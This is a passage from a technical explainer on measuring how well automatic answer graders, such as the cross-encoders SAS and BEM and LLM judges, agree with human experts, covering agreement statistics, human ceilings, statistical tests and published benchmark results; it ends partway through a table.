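$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between labels for the same answer. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and paired at random. In the example, the experts and the grader disagree on 29 of 200 answers, so $D_o = 0.145$. The pool of 400 labels has 311 "correct" and 89 "wrong", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability $D_e = 0.347$. Alpha is therefore 0.58, the same as kappa to two decimals.

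The advantage of alpha is that it can handle more than two graders, missing labels, and ordered grades. With ordered grades, it can count 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 1 against 2. Researchers customarily look for an alpha above 0.8, a threshold that Bulian and colleagues cite from Krippendorff and that their raters exceeded.

Rare labels can lower alpha sharply even when raw agreement is high. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Average agreement between pairs of the three coders was above 85% in each of these four, yet alpha was below 0.45. Nakamura and colleagues note that when positive labels are this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing a single label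 can change alpha dramatically.

Some measures define chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, so with two labels chance agreement is always 0.5. On the 200 answers, the grader scores 0.71 by this measure instead of 0.58, and the grader that accepts everything scores 0.50. A reader who sees only "kappa" in a report should check which one it is.

### What correlations measure

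Many studies skip verdicts and correlate the grader's raw scores with human labels. Three correlations are common, and all run from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of answers and asks whether the two sources put them in the same order. Its usual version for data with ties, $\tau_b$, is

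$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_x)(N - T_y)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite order, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each source.

Adding a constant to every score changes none of the three correlations, because Pearson's formula subtracts each source's mean and the ranks stay the same. If a grader gives each of the 150 correct answers a score of 0.9 and each of the 50 wrong answers 0.6, all three correlations with the experts' labels are 1. At a threshold of 0.5, however, this grader accepts every wrong answer, and its kappa is 0. At a threshold of 0.75, its grades would match all the experts' labels. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a good threshold may exist, but it doesn't show that the evaluator has chosen one.

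Correlation and agreement also differ in real data. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with expert ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. For relevance, one judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the experts' median rating, which many researchers would call moderate, but an alpha of only 0.25. Another judge, rating coherence, never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Its Spearman correlation of 0.56 doesn't show that it rarely used the ends of the scale.

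Correlations run into a different problem when human labels have only two or three levels. Take a second grader that also scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but gives all 200 answers different scores. It separates right from wrong perfectly. Yet its Spearman correlation with the experts' labels is only 0.75, and its Kendall $\tau_b$ is 0.61. The reason is that 200 answers form 19,900 pairs, and only $150 \times 50 = 7{,}500$ of them contain one correct and one wrong answer. The experts' labels tie on all the others, where the grader's scores don't, so

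$$\tau_b = \frac{7{,}500}{\sqrt{19{,}900 \times 7{,}500}} \approx 0.61$$

The grader that used only the scores 0.9 and 0.6 got 1 on the same measure. For two-level labels, the area under the ROC curve is a better summary. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, it is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and both graders got 1 on it.

Three-level labels cause similar trouble, and the choice of correlation can change which metric scores higher. On pairs of *SQuAD* answers with no words in common, Risch and colleagues found that their cross-encoder had a higher Pearson correlation with human labels than BERTScore with a similarity-trained model (0.56 against 0.52). Kendall's $\tau_b$ reversed the order, with 0.29 for the cross-encoder and 0.32 for BERTScore. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found the same reversal with Spearman's correlation. They argue that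 Pearson's correlation suits these labels poorly because it assumes continuous, normally distributed data, while the labels take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Pearson's correlation also treats the step from "dissimilar" to "approximately similar" as equal to the step from "approximately similar" to "equivalent", which no one has established.

The correlation with expert grades can be far higher when computed over whole exams than over single questions, because grading errors on individual answers partly cancel in the total.

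### The human ceiling

An automatic grader's accuracy is usually compared with how often people agree with each other, which is called the human ceiling. An accuracy of 85.5% would be disappointing if two experts agreed on 99% of the answers, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agreed on 86%. The previous section gave two examples of human agreement on short answers, 92% for Bulian and colleagues' raters and about 88% for the crowd workers who applied quiz rules.

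Researchers often make an unfair comparison between how often the grader agrees with the majority of several people and how often two individuals agree with each other. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. For example, suppose three experts each grade 90% of the answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The majority of the three is right with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$.

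| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 82% |
| A grader that is right 90% of the time with one expert | 82% |
| The same grader with the majority of three experts | 88% |
| A grader that is right only 84% of the time with the majority | 82% |
| One expert with a majority that includes that expert | 91% |

A grader exactly as good as the experts appears to beat them by six points, and a clearly worse one appears to match them. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which the expert gets credit for agreeing with their own vote. If experts tend to misgrade the same hard answers, the majority vote cancels fewer errors and both distortions shrink, but they don't disappear unless the experts always make their errors on the same answers.

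On pairs of *SQuAD* answers that share some words, the cross-encoder of Risch and colleagues has a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the human labels, while the row marked "Human" has 0.68. The human figure compares one annotator with another, but the cross-encoder's figure compares it with a majority label, for which a third person broke ties. This doesn't show that the cross-encoder judges similarity better than a person. A fair comparison would test the cross-encoder against each annotator separately, or hold out one annotator at a time and compare both that person and the cross-encoder with the rest.

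Noisy labels can also hide a grader's faults. Elangovan and colleagues examined a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge's alpha was 0.83, against 1.00 for the people. The 1.00 results from selecting only unanimous items, so it doesn't show that a new person would have done better than the judge. But the judge disagreed with the unanimous verdict on 11% of these items, and noise in the human labels is unlikely to explain that. On items where people are divided, even random labels can seem to agree well with human judgment, because when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any third answer will match one of them.

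Nakamura and colleagues focus more on the items that divided human coders. They held out one of their three coders at a time and checked how often 13 LLMs agreed with that person. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models agreed with the held-out coder about 89% of the time on texts where the other two coders agreed, and 66% where they didn't. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that evaluators shouldn't automatically count it as model error. That conclusion is reasonable for the divided items, but it doesn't excuse mistakes on the clear ones. Reporting the two groups separately lets an evaluator see both kinds of disagreement.

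Better grading instructions can also raise the ceiling set by agreement between human graders. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A low ceiling is therefore a reason to improve the instructions before testing any grader. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between human annotators of scientific questions, and concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against such labels. Two leading models agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.60, but this doesn't make the labels reliable, because models can share the same mistake.

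Agreement with experts can understate a grader's accuracy, even when the ceiling on agreement is reliable. If each expert is 90% accurate, a grader that was always right would agree with each of them only 90% of the time, so its extra accuracy would count as error. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) formally separates accuracy against an unobserved true label from agreement with pooled human labels, and notes that many benchmarks confuse the two.

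### How precise the figures are

The 200 answers are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different figures. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Measure | Estimate | Answers it rests on | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 200 | ±5 points |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 150 | ±4 points |
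| Specificity | 60% | 50 | ±14 points |

The specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so we can't tell from the experts' grades whether the grader misses about a quarter of the wrong answers or more than half. Kappa is also uncertain, ranging from about 0.44 to 0.72, or from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement.

The experts would need about 370 wrong answers to reduce the margin of error on specificity to 5 percentage points. If a quarter of the LLM's answers are wrong, they would have to grade nearly 1,500 answers to find that many.

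These margins assume that the answers are independent. Five LLMs answering the same 40 questions also produce 200 answers, but one misleading reference can cause five errors at once. The true margin is then wider, and the evaluator should estimate it by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

### Designing a sound comparison

At least two experts should grade the same answers independently, so that their agreement with each other can serve as a ceiling for the automatic grader's agreement with them. They should not see the automatic grader's verdict or know which system wrote the answer. An expert who sees "correct, 0.93" may accept a doubtful answer, which would inflate the automatic grader's measured agreement. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, followed this practice when testing an LLM judge.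 Its three annotators compared pairs of descriptions in random order, without knowing which method had produced which.

The experts and the grader should also judge the same thing. If the experts look up facts while the grader sees only the reference, some disagreements will arise because the grader lacked information, not because it compared the answers poorly. For a related reason, Nakamura and colleagues kept their coders from discussing difficult cases, because the coders would have developed shared interpretations that the models never saw. They acknowledge that trained coders who had discussed practice cases would probably have agreed more often.

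The evaluator has to choose the threshold on data other than the 200 answers. If the evaluator tries many thresholds on those answers and reports the best one, its result will partly reflect chance, and the grader will probably do worse on new answers. The same applies to choosing among several graders or prompts.

Wrong answers are often scarce, so an evaluator can add more, as long as they don't use the grader's own verdicts to select them. Searching only among answers the grader rejected would miss the wrong answers it accepts and make its specificity look far too high. Taking wrong answers from weaker LLMs avoids this bias, but their mistakes may be easier to spot. Once wrong answers are added, overall accuracy no longer describes ordinary use, so the evaluator should report sensitivity and specificity, or reweight the results to match the usual mix of right and wrong answers.

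Finally, an evaluation should report results separately for each type of answer. If 30 of the 50 wrong answers in the example were names and 20 were numbers, the grader might reject 26 of the wrong names but only 4 of the wrong numbers. Its specificity would be 87% on names and 20% on numbers, and the overall figure of 60% would not show this difference. The margins of error are wide with so few answers in each group, which is another reason to collect more wrong answers.

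### Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace human annotators, for which none of the measures above sets a passing score. They designed the test for LLMs, but it uses only the labels, so an evaluator can also apply it to a cross-encoder after using a threshold to convert its scores into verdicts. The test requires at least three annotators who have labelled the same items, and they find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

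The test holds out one annotator at a time and works as follows for correct-or-wrong labels:

1. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the held-out person.
2. Let $\rho^f$ be the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
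3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. If so, the model "wins" against that person.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts grade the 200 answers, and the evaluator holds out one of them. On 22 answers the grader alone contradicts the other two experts, and on 10 answers the held-out expert alone does so. The other answers are ties. The grader then scores $\rho^f = 178/200 = 0.89$ and the held-out expert scores $\rho^h = 190/200 = 0.95$. The grader's score is lower by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.028.

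The result depends on $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader wins easily at 0.2 ($t = -5.0$), even though it was the odd one out more than twice as often as the expert, but it doesn't win at 0.1 ($t = -1.4$). In their experiments, nearly every LLM passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

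They set the larger allowance because experts cost more to replace, but this makes the test most lenient where people may rely most on the labels. They accept other values if the researcher justifies them, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the considerations. In medical grading, for example, those consequences would be a reason for a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than 0.2.

The basic version of the test can also pass a poor grader when few answers are wrong. If only 20 of 200 answers are wrong and the experts grade every answer correctly, the grader that accepts everything scores just 0.10 below each expert. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it beats all three ($t = -4.7$) and passes. Similarly, in experiments by Calderon and colleagues, human annotators gave 89% of a set of summaries the top mark for consistency. A small LLM that did the same passed on that criterion, although its correlation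 with the human ratings across all four criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight. Reporting specificity would also expose the problem.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. With these allowances, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets using at least one prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features related to color but struggled with shape.

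Other researchers have since used the test to justify their LLM judges. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a question-answering paper, the judge beat all three annotators. The annotators in that paper and in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* were graduate students in language processing. Passing the test shows that the model could replace one of those students, but it is weaker evidence that the model could replace a physician or a physicist. When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant that measures whether the model or a non-expert comes closer to the expert's labels.

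The test also needs each annotator to label a fair number of items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated only 10 pairs each, which left the individual comparisons too weak to be informative. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, address this situation with a new test from a team that includes all three creators of the original. It never uses the annotators' identities. The procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and computes alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and computes alpha again. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a margin of

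$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

This means the model may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%. The more the experts agree, the smaller the model's margin, which reverses the leniency of the older test. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. In the case with 20 wrong answers and three perfect experts, the grader that accepts everything would clearly fail, because swapping in its labels would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

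Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), though that figure is somewhat generous because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results. On a text dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90, no model passed with the default prompt, and even the best one lowered alpha to 0.61.

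One image dataset had known true labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but recognizing objects in small pictures is very different from grading answers, and the test could not be checked this way on the other datasets.

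When human annotators barely agree, the margin is so wide that the test is meaningless. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Even perfect agreement among annotators doesn't help with mistakes they share with the model, such as trusting a mistyped reference.

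## How closely do cross-encoders match people on short answers?

Research on cross-encoder graders began with short answers, such as a name, a date or a phrase copied from a passage. Two early graders are still the usual points of comparison. In 2021, Risch and colleagues published SAS ("semantic answer similarity"), the cross-encoder that gave "tens of thousands" a score of 0.55 against "40,000". Bulian and colleagues published BEM ("BERT matching") in 2022. SAS is a similarity model and BEM is a trained answer grader, but it is hard to tell from comparing them whether training on graded answers helps.

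### SAS, a similarity model used as a grader

For English, Risch and colleagues used an existing cross-encoder, trained on the STS benchmark and based on RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer variant of BERT. No German equivalent existed, so they trained one on a machine translation of the same benchmark. Neither model takes the question as input.

They tested SAS on pairs of answers with human labels on three levels:

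- 0: the answers are completely dissimilar ("power steering" and "air conditioning").
- 1: the meaning is similar, but one answer is less detailed ("Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley").
- 2: the answers have the same meaning ("UV" and "ultraviolet").

The pairs came from three question-answering datasets. GermanQuAD is a German counterpart of *SQuAD*, and NQ-open consists of real Google queries.

| Dataset | Pairs | No shared words | Some shared words | What each pair contains |
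|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 942 | 566 | 376 | Two reference answers |
| GermanQuAD | 425 | 137 | 288 | Two reference answers |
| NQ-open | 3,658 | 3,118 | 540 | A reference and a system's answer |

For SQuAD and GermanQuAD, two of the researchers labelled every pair and a third broke ties. Each pair consists of two answers that different people, not systems, gave to the same question, and the dataset accepts both as correct. About 57% of the SQuAD pairs are nevertheless labelled "dissimilar". A perfect similarity model would give those pairs low scores, so an evaluator using it as a grader would reject answers that SQuAD counts as correct. The SQuAD and GermanQuAD results therefore show how well SAS judges similarity, and only NQ-open tests it on correctness.

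The next table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the human labels. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR are word-overlap scores from research on translation and summarization. METEOR also recognizes synonyms, so it can give credit to an answer that shares no words with the reference answer.

| Metric | SQuAD, none shared | SQuAD, some shared | German, none shared | German, some shared | NQ-open, none shared | NQ-open, some shared |
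|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, general model | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore, similarity model | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
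| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Second human annotator | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | – |

SAS has the highest correlation of any automatic metric in every column. But its lead doesn't show that cross-encoders are better than bi-encoders, because the bi-encoder and the similarity-trained BERTScore both used a smaller, 12-layer multilingual model.

SAS also appears to beat the second annotator on answers that share words, because of the unfair comparison with a majority label described in the previous section. The annotator scores higher on Kendall's $\tau_b$ in three of the four columns, but that measure is biased against SAS because it penalizes SAS for giving nearly every pair a different score.

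SAS does worst on the NQ-open pairs without shared words, which make up 85% of that dataset. Its correlation with the labels there is 0.31, so its scores explain only about 10% of the variation in them. The English model does well on its original task, scoring 91.47 out of 100 on the STS benchmark's test pairs, according to *Pretrained Models*, a list from Sentence Transformers, the software library that distributes it.

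Much of the drop probably comes from the labels, which *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes. Three annotators judged each answer collected from several systems. They worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and then marked the answer definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. They judged whether the answer was true, not whether it resembled the reference. One question asked who has the most Super Bowl rings, which could mean a player, a coach or a team. Two of the three annotators marked "Tom Brady" definitely correct, and each gave a different mark to "Pittsburgh Steelers". A similarity model could not, and should not, treat a quarterback and a football team as equivalent.

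Such cases are common. The competition's organizers examined 50 questions for which annotators had marked an answer definitely correct even though it didn't match the reference. An accepted answer meant the same as the reference in only 60% of them. In 20%, the question referred ambiguously to a person, thing or event, and in 14% the answer was either more specific or less specific than the reference.

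People also found these labels hard to assign. Two annotators chose the same mark out of three 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.54), and agreed on whether an answer was definitely correct 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). These figures are the nearest thing to a human ceiling for NQ-open, because Risch and colleagues had no individual labels for that dataset and so could not compute a human correlation.

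### Why the lead depended on the correlation

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus repeated the comparison in 2022 with rank correlations. They removed duplicates from all three datasets. They also corrected some labels in NQ-open and removed its vague questions, which left 3,559 pairs in that dataset. The table compares SAS with the metric that came closest to it, BERTScore using the similarity-trained model. The Pearson figures come from the original study and the Spearman figures from the re-analysis.

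| Pairs | SAS, Pearson | BERTScore, Pearson | SAS, Spearman | BERTScore, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, none shared | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD, some shared | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NQ-open, none shared | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| NQ-open, some shared | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| German, none shared | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| German, some shared | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

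SAS loses its lead on English pairs without shared words, where evaluators most need something better than string rules. It keeps its lead everywhere else, including on German pairs without shared words. The sample is too small to show that SAS falls behind on those English pairs, because with 565 pairs a correlation near 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.07.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus observe that SAS scores are heavily skewed towards 0, which probably explains why the choice of correlation measure matters so much. A made-up example with two right answers and eight wrong ones shows the effect.

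| | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.01, then 0.03 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Grader B | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.50, and 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Grader A scores one right answer at 0.90 but misses the other, ranking it below seven wrong answers, although all eight scores are close to 0. The large gap between 0.90 and the other scores raises A's Pearson correlation. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of that gap has no effect, and the missed answer's low rank reduces the correlation heavily. When most of a metric's scores are crowded together near 0, their order is largely noise, and a rank correlation gives that noise full weight.

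For grading, the order of answers far below the threshold doesn't matter. At a threshold of 0.5, grader A gets nine of the ten verdicts right, and grader B can't do better at any threshold. A low rank correlation can therefore make a usable grader look poor. SAS does fairly well on the clearest SQuAD cases. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found only 16 pairs on which it completely contradicted the labels. Seven of the more than 500 dissimilar pairs scored above 0.5, and nine similar pairs scored below 0.25. Neither study reports accuracy at a threshold, so we can't tell from the correlations how many verdicts SAS would get right.

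The corrections to NQ-open also call for some caution, because the researchers looked for wrong labels only among the pairs where SAS disagreed most with people. This would be expected to favor SAS, and SAS did gain more from the corrections than the other metrics. Even so, it didn't regain its lead on pairs without shared words.

The largest group of errors involved names, so Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus trained the bi-encoder further on 39,593 pairs of American public figures' names. About 14,000 pairs were known variants of the same person's name. A cross-encoder labelled the rest, which were random pairings. Using the new model in BERTScore raised its Spearman correlation on NQ-open pairs without shared words from 0.23 to 0.26, so the extra training on names helped only a little.

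They also measured speed on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Scoring the NQ-open pairs took about ten minutes with SAS, three with BERTScore, two with the bi-encoder and ten seconds with string rules. They concluded that bi-encoders are more practical. But ten minutes is hardly an obstacle for an evaluator with a few thousand answers, and SAS was slower partly because its model is larger.

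### BEM, a model trained to grade

Bulian and colleagues trained their model on the task itself, using human ratings of whether a candidate answer could replace the reference under the definition of answer equivalence given earlier. To collect realistic answers, they divided SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five copies of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, each on four of the parts. Each copy then answered the questions in the part it hadn't seen. People rated the answers that didn't match the reference, which produced 9,090 training examples with one rating each.

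BEM is a BERT-base model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Training took one pass through the examples and less than five minutes on one of Google's specialized processors, and the researchers didn't search for better training settings. Collecting the human ratings was more expensive than training the model.

The test set has 5,831 examples with answers from three other systems. Two of the rival metrics, BLEURT and LERC, are also trained. BLEURT was trained to rate the quality of generated sentences. For LERC, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020, *MOCHA*) trained BERT-base on human scores from 1 to 5 for answers about stories, blog posts and Wikipedia articles. For the "tuned" column, Bulian and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the training set.

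| Metric | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | – | 0.64 |
| LERC | – | 80.7% | 0.68 |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| BEM, symmetric version | 84.6% | – | 0.72 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |

The first row, exact match, is the baseline. The set contains no exact matches, so this metric marks every answer wrong, which is correct for the 54.7% that the raters also rejected. BEM's lead of about seven points over token F1 with a tuned threshold is far too large to be due to chance in a set of this size. More surprisingly, tuned token F1 beats both BLEURT and LERC, probably because answers extracted from the same passage often differ only in where they start and stop.

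BEM came close to the 92% agreement between people. Its accuracy was 90.7% on answers from XLNet, the system for which Bulian and colleagues collected most of their multiple ratings. The true gap is probably wider than 1.3 points, because BEM was compared with the majority vote where an example had several ratings. BEM was nearly as accurate on answers from the other two systems, at 88.8% and 89.5%, although it was trained only on ALBERT's answers.

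The first section's experiments with different inputs also used XLNet's answers. With 2,448 examples, the small gain from adding the question amounts to about 35 verdicts, and the small loss from also adding the passage amounts to about 29. Differences this small could be partly due to chance in training. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for the question. Their model's average Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.742 when it received only the reference and the candidate, 0.723 with the question added, and 0.726 with both the question and the passage added. They suspected that few of their candidates required the passage. Together, the two studies suggest that most short answers can be graded from the reference and candidate alone, and that a model needs suitable training examples to benefit from more input.

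Making BEM symmetric lowered its performance more than leaving out the question did, and left it only slightly better than tuned token F1. SAS was trained on symmetric similarity ratings, which don't distinguish adding a detail from omitting one.

### Two checks outside SQuAD

Bulian and colleagues also tested BEM on 300 answers to NQ-open questions, again without exact matches, and agreed with its grades on 87%. They took this as evidence that BEM works on harder datasets, but they didn't report how many of the answers were correct. In the EfficientQA competition, annotators marked only 13% of the non-matching answers definitely correct. If the share was similar here, a grader that rejected all 300 answers would also have scored about 87%. The 300 answers came from a different system, however, and the share may have been higher, so the result is hard to interpret.

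The second check has a similar problem, but with mostly correct answers. In *Encyclopedic VQA*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of questions about pictures, such as what year a particular lighthouse was automated. To check whether BEM was a suitable grader for the dataset, they had six experts answer a sample of 100 questions while looking at the relevant Wikipedia page, and collected three answers to each question. Another person, whom the researchers call an expert, then judged whether each answer matched the reference.

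BEM gave the same verdict as this judge in 96% of cases. It was stricter in 3% and more lenient in 1%. Exact match agreed in only 68%, even with allowances such as accepting years that were off by one. It erred only by rejecting answers that the judge accepted.

People, not models, wrote the answers in this test, copying facts from an encyclopedia. Most were right. On 86 of the 100 questions, BEM judged that the majority of the experts' answers matched the reference. If about 14% of all the answers were wrong, BEM accepted about three of only about 42 wrong answers. Its specificity would then be roughly 93%, with a wide margin of error. The study is good evidence that BEM recognizes differently worded correct answers, but weaker evidence that it catches wrong ones.

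Li and colleagues later compared several graders on more datasets. Exact match and token F1 agreed well with people on NQ-open and HotpotQA, another set of questions with short answers. A trained cross-encoder built on RoBERTa was more consistent across datasets and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 did, but Li and colleagues' own grader, which needs less compute, did better on short answers. So the advantage of a cross-encoder over string rules depends heavily on how many answers are neither exact matches nor obviously wrong. BEM's test set leaves out exact matches, so string rules look worse on it than they would on a full set of answers.

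### Does training on graded answers help?

SAS's correlation of 0.56 and BEM's accuracy of 89.7% measure different things on different data, so they can't show whether BEM grades better because it was trained on graded answers. The Spearman correlations aren't comparable either. BEM's 0.79 is for pairs with and without shared words combined, where token F1 alone reaches 0.69. SAS's results are for the two groups separately, and token F1 is 0 by definition on pairs without shared words. The underlying models also differ in size, and neither study tested the other's grader.

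Chen and colleagues had already made a cleaner comparison in 2020. They trained one copy of BERT-base on the STS benchmark and another on human scores for answers. Both copies received only the reference and the candidate. They tested both on the same datasets, always leaving the test dataset out of the second copy's training. The average Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.653 for the copy trained on STS and 0.742 for the copy trained on graded answers, though the training sets differed in size.

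They also wrote 200 pairs of candidate answers that differ in one crucial respect. In one example, Taylor gave Kendall a raise and a promotion, and the question asks how you would describe Taylor. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is correct and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is wrong, although both use the same words. The full version of LERC, which also received the question and passage and had extra training on multiple-choice questions, scored the better answer higher in 80.3% of pairs. The similarity model did so in 66.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

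The benefit was uneven, however. On a dataset of everyday stories, LERC's correlation with people's scores was 0.69 and the similarity model's was 0.45. The two models were practically equal on DROP and Quoref, the datasets most like SQuAD, where the references are mostly short extracts from Wikipedia. Training on graded answers from the same dataset made a clear difference there. On Quoref's validation set, the similarity model's correlation was 0.69. LERC's was 0.70 when it was trained on other datasets and 0.79 when it was trained on all of them, including Quoref.

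This pattern fits the BEM results. LERC was trained on about 31,000 graded answers, more than three times as many as BEM, but still did worse than token F1 on SQuAD. BEM was trained on answers to SQuAD questions, so some of its advantage probably comes from training and testing on the same kind of material. That advantage is likely to shrink on a new dataset.

A cross-encoder may not need training on graded answers. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested graders on 3,000 LLM answers that people had marked as matching or not matching the reference. BEM agreed with people on 82.3% of answers and GPT-4o on 83.6%. A ready-made cross-encoder trained on entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another, also reached 83.6% with no training on graded answers. Marking every answer as a match would have scored just over 70%. The entailment model was larger than BEM and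 had learned from about 885,000 sentence pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of training. But entailment has a direction, like answer equivalence and unlike sentence similarity. "She was born in Paris in 1950" entails "She was born in Paris", but the second doesn't entail the first. Similarly, a grader should reject an answer that leaves out the year when the question asks for it.

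## Can a cross-encoder grade the long answers that LLMs write?

Most answers in the previous section were a few words long, but LLMs usually reply in sentences and often reason for a page before giving an answer. Two studies in 2023 found that automatic graders were unreliable on such replies. In April 2026, a cross-encoder trained on LLM answers graded long replies about as accurately as LLM judges roughly 60 times its size. These findings are compatible because the 2023 graders had not been trained on long answers, and the long replies in the 2026 study ended in a short, easily checked answer.

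### The doubts of 2023

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared BEM and two LLM judges with human judgment. For 301 questions from NQ-open, they collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up answers in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered from memory. One received only the question and tended to write long statements, while the other was first given 64 sample questions with their answers.

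Two of the researchers judged every answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those. The table shows the percentage of answers each grader accepted for five of the systems.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
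| InstructGPT, with 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD (looks up answers) | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
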